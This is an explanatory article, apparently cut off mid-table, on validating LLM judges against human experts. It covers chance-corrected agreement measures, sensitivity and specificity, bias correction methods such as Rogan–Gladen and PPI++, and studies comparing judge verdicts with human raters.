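# LLM judges checked against human experts, and the validation of evaluation pipelines for non-deterministic agents

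## What an LLM judge is and how agreement with experts is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. It follows grading instructions and returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges to test chatbots, question-answering systems and agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a database. Each time developers change a prompt, swap in a new model or rebuild part of the system, they rerun the same test cases and the judge grades the results.

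The judge stands in for a human expert, so developers need to know how often the two would agree. The percentage of matching verdicts can be very misleading, because a judge that never finds a fault still scores well when most answers are correct. Researchers encountered the same problem decades ago with human raters and diagnostic tests, and most of the measures below come from that work.

### Why string comparison and expert grading fall short

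Tests of this kind usually use a gold set, a fixed list of test cases, each with a reference answer that an expert has specified as correct. The simplest way to grade a new output is to compare it with the reference answer character by character. This works when only one output can be correct, such as the letter of an option in a multiple-choice test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the general case in terms of sets. Every question has a set of correct answers, and grading means deciding whether the output belongs to it. When answers are written in ordinary language, this set is too large to list in advance, because any paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct.

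Exact string comparison can mark correct answers wrong. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but a model may well write "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and neither matches. The same problem occurs with numbers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a benchmark grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

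Programmers can loosen the rule by stripping punctuation, searching the output for a keyword, or counting the words it shares with the reference. Word-overlap scores still miss many correct answers, according to research reviewed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes BLEU and ROUGE, the standard overlap scores from machine translation and summarisation, as ineffective for open-ended questions. A looser rule also accepts some wrong answers. For example, a search for "FBI" accepts the sentence "the FBI had no part in it".

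Human experts can do all of this easily, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, people from the relevant occupation compared deliverables side by side, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With three outputs per task, three graders per output and 220 tasks, the design required 1,980 comparisons for each model. If every comparison took its own sitting, that would be about a year of one person's working time. Ranking several models' work in one sitting takes less time, but is still too slow for a team to repeat after every change of prompt.

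Expert grading is expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers grade AI-written work on 30 legal tasks and valued their time at roughly $48,500. Oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour (*Metric Match*, 2026). Experts therefore typically grade only a sample, while the judge grades everything. Comparing their verdicts on that sample shows how far to trust the judge. The expert's verdict on an output is called its expert label, and the outputs with both an expert label and a judge verdict form the calibration set.

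### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms of judging, and developers still use all of them.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits a team that wants to know whether version B beats version A. It scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. A win also doesn't show how much better the winning answer is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a judge's choices between two answers look decisive although its separate scores for them hardly differ.

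In single-answer, or pointwise, grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score or a pass or fail, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Each new version needs one verdict per test case, however many earlier versions exist. Zheng and colleagues expected that separate scores might not reflect small differences between answers, and that absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise choices when someone replaces the judge model.

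Yang and colleagues compared rubric scores with pairwise choices, using lawyers as graders. They had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each piece of legal work at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Pairwise choices recovered that order far better, with a mean rank correlation per task of 0.91 against 0.15 for rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The gap was much narrower for individual judgments, where pairwise choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. LLM graders showed the same pattern. The study used quality differences created by prompting and only one collection of rubrics, so its results don't establish that rubrics are worse in general. Rubrics also make debugging easier because they show a developer which criterion an answer failed.

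In reference-based grading, the judge receives the question, the output and a reference answer, and checks whether the output and the reference mean the same thing. Because the judge doesn't have to work out the correct answer itself, its grades can be much more accurate. Chandak and colleagues measured how well the model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the true grades on a set of mathematics problems. Agreement rose from 0.72 without a reference answer to 0.98 with one on Scott's π, a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect.

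Matching an answer to a reference is sometimes harder than checking the answer directly. Suppose the task is to produce a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Checking for a cycle is simple, but checking whether the graph is the same as a reference graph is a hard computational problem, and a different graph may be just as correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes how judges without a reference tend to give credit to wrong answers, while judges that have only a reference mark down correct answers that it leaves out.

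### The 2023 origin

Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and carried out what they described as its first systematic study. They introduced two sources of human verdicts, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from six models, and GPT-4, then the strongest available judge, graded the same pairs.

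When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random choice would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. These results made the method respectable and people still quote them, but they are dated because GPT-4 is now several generations old. The voters, whom the paper calls expert-level, were mostly graduate students judging general chatbot answers, which is very different from oncologists judging treatment advice. Agreement also rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the two models being compared grew, so the overall figures partly reflect the choice of six models of very unequal quality.

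A judge whose answers are close to the average opinion can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no knowledge that they lack. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each person independently picks the majority's answer 90% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with each of them in 90%.

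### The agreement measures, worked through on 100 answers

In a hypothetical calibration set of 100 answers with pass/fail verdicts, experts find 80 correct. The judge passes 72 of those 80 answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experts: wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases with matching verdicts. Here the judge and the experts agree on 72 passes and 14 fails, so raw agreement is 86%.

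A judge that passes every answer would agree with the experts on all 80 correct answers and none of the wrong ones, for a raw agreement of 80%. This differs by only six points from the raw agreement of the previous judge, which catches most errors.

Cohen's kappa (κ) repairs this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

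κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Experts pass 80% of answers and the judge passes 78%, so by chance both would pass the same answer in 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of cases and both would fail it in 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%. That gives p_e = 0.668. With observed agreement of 0.86, κ = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58. For the judge that passes everything, p_e = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, which equals its observed agreement, so κ is 0.

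Some papers report both raw agreement and κ, which is good practice. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, a majority vote of five LLM judges matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 answers (92%), with a κ of 0.80. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 60%.

Agreement and κ are only comparable if they are calculated on the same cases, and for pairwise verdicts they sometimes aren't. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that one judge matched the human choice in 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a κ of only 0.51, and they treat the difference as a measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance. Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole difference, because chance agreement between two equally common choices is 50%, and 84.9% agreement would then give a κ of about 0.70. The raw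 figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, while the κ presumably includes them, in which case much of the difference comes from the ties.

Neither number separates the two kinds of error a judge can make, so one has to read the table row by row. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, here 72/80 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails, here 14/20 = 0.70. A developer who wants to catch faults before release will care mostly about specificity, because this judge passes three in ten wrong outputs.

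Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60. A judge that guesses scores 0, and so does one that passes everything (1 + 0 − 1). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.80, and gives the same information as J on another scale. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, is a poor substitute because it leaves out the wrong answers that the judge correctly fails. On this table, F1 is 0.91 for the real judge and 0.89 for the one that passes everything.

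Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using J instead of raw agreement or κ, mainly because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many of the answers are correct, whereas raw agreement and κ do. If 95% of the answers in the example are correct instead of 80%, and the judge's error rates stay the same, raw agreement rises to 89%, κ drops to 0.34, and J stays at 0.60. So as a team's system improves and errors become rarer, κ can fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

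The choice of measure can decide which judge a team adopts. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85), but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three candidate judges. In 75% of cases, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best, compared with 68% for raw agreement. They drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which made half of the judges worse than a coin toss, so the margin may be different among realistic candidates. J gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, so a team that must investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer Judge B despite its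 lower J.

They also argue that κ measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance has no purpose when one of the two is the truth. That holds as long as the expert label is the truth. In the GDPval study, however, experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, which makes the expert another fallible rater. κ is useful for such labels because it puts judge–expert and expert–expert agreement on the same scale. Sensitivity and specificity still describe a judge's errors better wherever experts can settle on a verdict.

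Plain κ handles two raters and unordered labels. Researchers turn to Krippendorff's alpha (α) when there are more than two raters, when the verdicts lie on an ordered scale, or when some raters have skipped some items. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, a researcher can weight disagreements by squared distance, so that a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. Plain κ counts both disagreements equally. For two raters with pass/fail labels, κ and α are almost the same, and both are 0.58 for the table above.

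Researchers can also compare a judge's repeated verdicts this way, treating each repetition as another rater. This measures test–retest reliability, which is not evidence that the judge is right. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the answer shown first would agree with itself perfectly.

All of these figures are estimates, and the ones about wrong answers are usually based on few cases. The specificity of 0.70 comes from 20 answers, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so this judge might miss anywhere from one in seven errors to half of them. The sensitivity is based on 80 answers, so its interval is much narrower, from 0.81 to 0.95.

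### Three meanings of "calibration"

A team can act on these numbers, but the terminology for doing so is confusing because "calibration" has three different meanings in the literature.

Calibrating an LLM judge can mean adjusting it to agree more closely with human experts. Developers look at the cases where the judge and the experts differ, rewrite the rubric or the prompt (or retrain the judge), and measure agreement again. Anthropic uses the word in this sense when it advises teams to calibrate LLM judges closely with human experts.

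Another is to keep the judge as it is and use its measured sensitivity and specificity to correct the reported pass rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This matters because a judge's errors may not cancel out. In the table, the judge's pass rate of 78% is close to the experts' 80% only because its 8 wrongful fails and 6 wrongful passes nearly do.

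The remaining sense of "calibration" comes from forecasting and concerns the judge's stated confidence. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) defines it, a judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explains that with a calibrated judge, a system can send the doubtful cases to a human or a more expensive model. Many judges don't meet this requirement. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o mostly reported 90–100% confidence while their accuracy was well below that.

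Confidence of this kind is separate from agreement with experts. A judge that answered "0.8" to every item in the table would be perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense, since 80% of the answers are correct, but it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, Afrin and Shihab show that a judge can rank answers well while its probabilities are badly off. From here on, calibration means measuring a judge against expert labels and then adjusting the judge or correcting its scores.

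### Where randomness enters

The table assumes one fixed output and one fixed verdict for each test case, but with agents neither is fixed. A language model normally draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs (attempts at the same task) may follow quite different paths. The agent's tools and surroundings also vary. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow responses, rate limits, unstable services and the test software's own rules for timeouts and retries, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also names tool execution and timing. The judge is a language model too, and may grade the same transcript (the full record of a run) differently on a second reading. Researchers separate these sources by repeating one stage while holding the earlier ones fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work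 with images, repeated whole runs and then, separately, had the judge grade the same finished transcripts three times. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on coding agents, adds a stage in between, in which the test system plans and carries out its browser interactions again on the same output from the coding model.

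## Statistical theory: what a judge's errors do to a reported score

In the 100-answer example, the judge's wrongful fails and wrongful passes nearly cancelled out. How well they cancel depends on the system's accuracy and the kind of mistakes it makes, and both can change with the next version. Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests, where the share of people who test positive usually differs from the share who are ill. Their methods apply to LLM judges almost unchanged, with the same weaknesses.

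### From true accuracy to reported pass rate

Let θ be the system's true accuracy, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. A pass can come about in two ways. Either the answer is correct (probability θ) and the judge passes it (q1), or the answer is wrong (1 − θ) and the judge passes it anyway (1 − q0). The sum is the pass rate p that the judge will report on average:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

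For the example, this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78. Collecting the terms in θ turns the formula into a straight line whose slope is Youden's J:

p = J·θ + (1 − q0)

With the example's numbers, p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A system that gets everything wrong still scores 30%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Any change in true accuracy appears in the pass rate at 60% of its size. If a new version raises true accuracy from 80% to 85%, the pass rate rises from 78% to 81%.

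Lee and colleagues also use these two error rates in an illustration. They point out that the reported score equals the true accuracy when that accuracy is 75%. The judge's score is too high for systems below that level and too low for those above it. A team that gradually improves a poor system will see both effects even if the judge never changes.

A judge's errors can more than double a reported score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two models that answered 33% and 31% of a set of law questions correctly. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 72% and 70% of their responses.

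### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. It corrects a reported pass rate of 78% to (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.80, the true rate.

The denominator is J. Dividing by it restores real changes to their full size, but it enlarges errors by the same factor. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected accuracy when J is 0.6, and ten points when J is 0.1. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². For n judged outputs and a separate calibration set with m1 correct and m0 wrong answers, the variance is approximately

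[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The first term is sampling error in the pass rate, and it shrinks as the judge grades more outputs. The other two terms reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and only more expert labels can reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and the team's experts have labeled 100 outputs, 80 as correct and 20 as wrong. The corrected accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of about ±12 points. The raw pass rate has a margin of only ±2.6 points, but the judge's errors bias the rate itself.

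A much simpler estimate uses only the experts' labels. They found 80 of the 100 answers correct, which gives 80% with a margin of ±8 points. Using the judge makes the estimate worse, since even with an unlimited number of judged outputs the margin would only fall to ±11 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps when true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and hurts outside that range. The researchers measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

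The correction can also damage a ranking, because a small calibration set can add more error through noise than the correction removes in bias. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate on 100 random splits of the Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw verdicts never produced the true order, while corrected verdicts produced it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, raw verdicts produced the true order in 86% of splits and corrected verdicts in only 46%. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, corrected verdicts produced the true order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for raw verdicts.

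Specificity is the harder rate to measure, because good systems produce few wrong answers. With only 20 wrong answers in the example, the interval for specificity ran from 48% to 85%. A pass rate of 78% would mean a true accuracy of 68% at the low end of that interval and 84% at the high end. To estimate specificity to within five points, the team would need about 320 wrong answers, which means about 1,600 expert labels when one answer in five is wrong. If the system improves until only one in twenty is wrong, the team would need more than 6,000 labels.

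Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then choosing how many correct and wrong answers to add. For this example, their rule gives about 67 correct and 33 wrong. That split is barely better than the 80 and 20 from random sampling, and it requires finding the extra wrong answers first.

### Reusing a calibration set on a new version

Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because a team can label one calibration set and use it to correct the score of every later version without paying the experts again. This works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulated a system with 50% accuracy and calibration sets whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%. With the judge's error rates held fixed, the correction remained unbiased across that range, while the other methods they tested did not. In the running example, the version that really improves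 to 85% gets a pass rate of 81%. Correcting this with the old calibration set gives the right accuracy, (0.81 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.85.

Now suppose that a prompt change leaves accuracy at 80% but makes the wrong answers more plausible, perhaps by adding confident explanations. The judge catches fewer of them, so its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The pass rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.81. The team again uses the old calibration set to correct the pass rate, gets 85%, and wrongly concludes that accuracy has improved by five points.

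| New version | True accuracy | Specificity | Pass rate | Corrected with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 85% | 0.70 | 81% | 85% |
| More plausible errors | 80% | 0.55 | 81% | 85% |

The judge's pass rate is the same in both cases, so the team cannot tell them apart with any formula that uses only that pass rate and the old labels. It needs expert labels on the new version.

Fiedler gives the size of this error in general. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the changes in sensitivity and specificity since calibration, and J is the value from the old calibration set, then

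bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

Here that is [0 − 0.20 × (−0.15)] / 0.60 = +0.05. By the same formula, a change in sensitivity has four times the effect of an equal change in specificity when 80% of answers are correct.

A quick check with a few new labels will probably miss the problem. If each version contributes 20 wrong answers, the standard error of the difference in specificity is 15 points, as large as the drop itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the team would need about 160 wrong answers from each version, which would take about 800 expert labels per version.

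When two versions are compared using a shared calibration, the specificity term in the numerator cancels, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. If J is positive, the correction can't change which version scores higher. It makes both the gap and its interval wider, so it doesn't help a team that only wants to know whether version B beats version A.

### Prediction-powered inference

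Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the experts' labels as the main estimate and uses the judge only to adjust it. PPI++ is a refinement that chooses the size of the adjustment. It requires expert labels from the version under test, and works like this:

1. Experts grade a random sample of 100 outputs and find 80 correct.
2. The judge grades the same 100 outputs and passes 78.
3. The judge grades 1,000 further outputs from the same version and passes, say, 80%.
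4. The judge's pass rate is two points higher on the large set than on the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than usual. PPI++ adds a fraction λ of those two points to the experts' figure.

As a formula, with Ȳ for the share of the sample that the experts found correct,

estimate = Ȳ + λ·(judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. Any value fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two pass rates are equal on average and their difference cancels out over many samples. The best value is the one with the lowest variance. For m expert labels and n further judged outputs, it is

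λ = [n / (n + m)] · θ(1 − θ)·J / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, λ is about 0.51, so the estimate is 80% + 0.51 × 2 points = 81%. Rogan–Gladen gives 83% on the same data. The methods differ most when the judge is poor. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the expert labels alone, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes useless because it divides by J.

With the example's error rates, 100 expert labels and 1,000 further judged outputs, the 95% margins are as follows.

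| Method | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11.8 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±7.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this ordering holds generally. In large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and for pass/fail verdicts no standard, well-behaved estimator improves on PPI++.

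They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set. PPI++ produced 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, against 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval of 0.96 covers almost every possible win rate. However, each calibration set had fewer than 50 votes, and by the textbook formula those votes alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26. The judges, which had values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision here.

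PPI++ also gives a wrong score when a team reuses labels from an earlier version. For the version that really improved to 85%, it would report 80% + 0.51 × 3 points = 81.5%, because it counts only about half of the 3-point rise in the judge's pass rate as real improvement. Fiedler shows that correcting this error while using another version's labels requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. A team therefore has to choose between labeling outputs from each version and assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same across versions.

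### The comparison whose sign reversed

Fiedler tested what happens when that assumption fails. In the simulations, one system was truly five points more accurate than the other, and the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity for each system. One set of simulations lowered J while keeping it 0.05 higher for one system than for the other. Even at moderate J, Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely, and their coverage worsened as J fell. Separate calibration removed much of the bias but left very noisy estimates. Coverage of the PPI++ intervals stayed close to the nominal 95% throughout.

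Another set held J at 0.3 for one system and raised it for the other. When the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw pass rates.

Fiedler then used real model outputs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. It has an answer key, so the true accuracies were available without experts. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The judges' J varied greatly with the subject and with the model they were judging:

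| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 |

In biology, Gemma 3 outperformed Qwen by 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so the raw pass rates put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction using labels for Qwen's responses alone, as a team might if Qwen were its existing system and Gemma 3 the challenger. The correction widened the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the corrected deficit was 22 points,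 so both analyses put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

Rogan–Gladen still performed poorly with labels for both models. With Mistral Large, its interval ran from a deficit of 64 points to a lead of 53. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about 14 points, and three of its four intervals (two judges, each with two labelling budgets) excluded the true value.

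The maths result is in some ways more worrying, because there was little warning of the error. The two models were nearly tied, both judges were reasonably good, and the measured differences in J could have been due to chance. Shared Rogan–Gladen still gave Qwen statistically significant leads of 8.9 and 5.7 points. With the same total number of labels, PPI++ estimated the gap at less than one point, and its intervals contained the true difference.

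Fiedler recommends that teams report J for each model and the difference in J between them, as warning signs rather than a pass/fail test. The difference in J can be a poor warning sign, though. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These changes partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. In the bias formula, however, changes in opposite directions add up. The shared correction put Gemma's accuracy at 61% when it was really 39%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

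The judges in this study had neither an answer key nor the model's final answer, which probably explains many of the low values of J. Judges that grade against a reference answer should usually make smaller errors.

### How much expert labelling a judge can save

In the running example, PPI++ reduced the margin from ±7.8 to ±6.5 points. Without a judge, the team would have needed 144 expert labels to achieve that margin, so the judge had the same effect as 44 additional labels. Judging 5,000 further outputs instead of 1,000 raises the equivalent number of expert labels from 144 to only 149, and judging an unlimited number raises it to just over 150. More verdicts add so little because the judge can remove only the part of the sampling error that its verdicts reflect.

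Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this ceiling applies to every unbiased method of combining pass/fail verdicts with a random sample of expert labels. The judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdict and the judge's. For the example, ρ² is 0.34 and the maximum is 1.5.

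Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 answers are correct and the judge errs on 10. The most informative judge with that many errors catches all 10 wrong answers and wrongly fails 10 correct ones, so half of the answers it fails are correct. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each expert label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If some of the 10 errors are wrong answers that the judge passes, each label is worth less than that.

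A judge's raw agreement with experts doesn't determine how many expert labels it can save. Dorner and colleagues show that at any level of agreement below 100%, a judge can save none. With 86% agreement, the reported score can also be wrong by up to 14 points in either direction. To guarantee that two systems two points apart are ranked correctly, a team relying on agreement alone would need more than 99% agreement on each system.

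A judge can reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when the judge grades yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every system under test correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The best system's answers then differ from the judge's most often, so it receives the lowest score.

To check the limit on real data, the researchers replaced the answer key of MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, with a judge model's answers. Almost every combination of judge and system stayed below a factor of two, often far below. The exceptions were flagship models judging Llama 2 7B, a much weaker system. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to two in some cases but never reached it. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system, so it still applies to newer models.

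### Ways around the limit

The most promising way around the theorem is to make judging easier than the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes only a fraction ε of the system's errors, the ceiling on the gain from PPI++ rises to 2/ε. A judge with half as many errors as the system could in principle quadruple the value of the labels, and one with a tenth as many could multiply it by 20. The actual gain can be well below the ceiling. In the example, the judge errs on 14 answers and the system on 20, which allows a factor of almost 3, but the judge achieves only 1.5.

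Reference answers are one way to make judging easier, and the agreement Chandak and colleagues measured with them suggests the gain can be large. Experts still have to write them, but a team can then reuse them on every version, assuming they cover the correct answers a new version might give.

Judges can also output a probability instead of a pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B, using the probability it assigned to each system's answer. The savings increased in every case and slightly exceeded a factor of two for a system that was 5% less accurate than the judge. For a system stronger than the judge, the savings stayed below a factor of two.

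Another approach accepts some bias in the estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by finding the values that make all the expert and judge verdicts most probable. They restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which prevents a small calibration set from producing absurd values. They derive this range from the calibration labels, and it narrows as more labels become available.

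On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the unstratified alternatives, roughly what 10% more expert labels would achieve. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on the first dataset and by more than 30% on the second. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

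This advantage depends on an assumption about the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues analyse what happens when a team fixes those rates at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias remains however much data the team collects, so with enough data the unrestricted method performs better. When failures are rare, a wrong value for how often the judge fails correct outputs does the most damage. The researchers' working method uses ranges instead of fixed values, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the method's use of the same calibration labels twice.

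*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge's errors in more detail, for systems that retrieve documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. Its statistical model allows the judge's behaviour to depend on whether the retrieval succeeded, whether the system declined to answer, and whether the answer was correct. The team considered a simpler model in which each verdict depended only on the fact it was meant to assess, but their preliminary analyses didn't support it. That simpler model makes much the same assumption as Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration set. Dropping that assumption adds 18 parameters, and the team needs expert labels or prior assumptions to estimate each of them.

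## Agreement studies: judges compared with human raters and domain experts

Measuring a judge's error rates requires comparing its verdicts with those of people. Norman and colleagues describe their study as the largest systematic one of this kind. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes for either answer or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, in fields such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively right. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with one answer already labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

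All the judges used the same prompt template. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the results may understate what the reasoning models can do.

### Chance, ties and the gap between agreement and κ

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human votes in 79% to 85% of cases, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They estimate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of about 0.48.

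Chance correction can't explain the whole gap, as the figures for one of these judges have already shown. The researchers' own value for chance agreement makes the mismatch larger. They put it at about one third, which is right for three equally common verdicts, but with that value 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78.

The other two benchmarks allow a check because their labels contain no ties. When the two verdicts are equally common, κ is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Correcting for chance then lowers the figure by the disagreement rate, so 90% agreement becomes a κ of 0.80. The table shows this calculation for the averages of the 21 judges.

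| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Gap between agreement and κ | Part due to two-way chance correction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 38.6 points | 16.9 points | 21.7 points |
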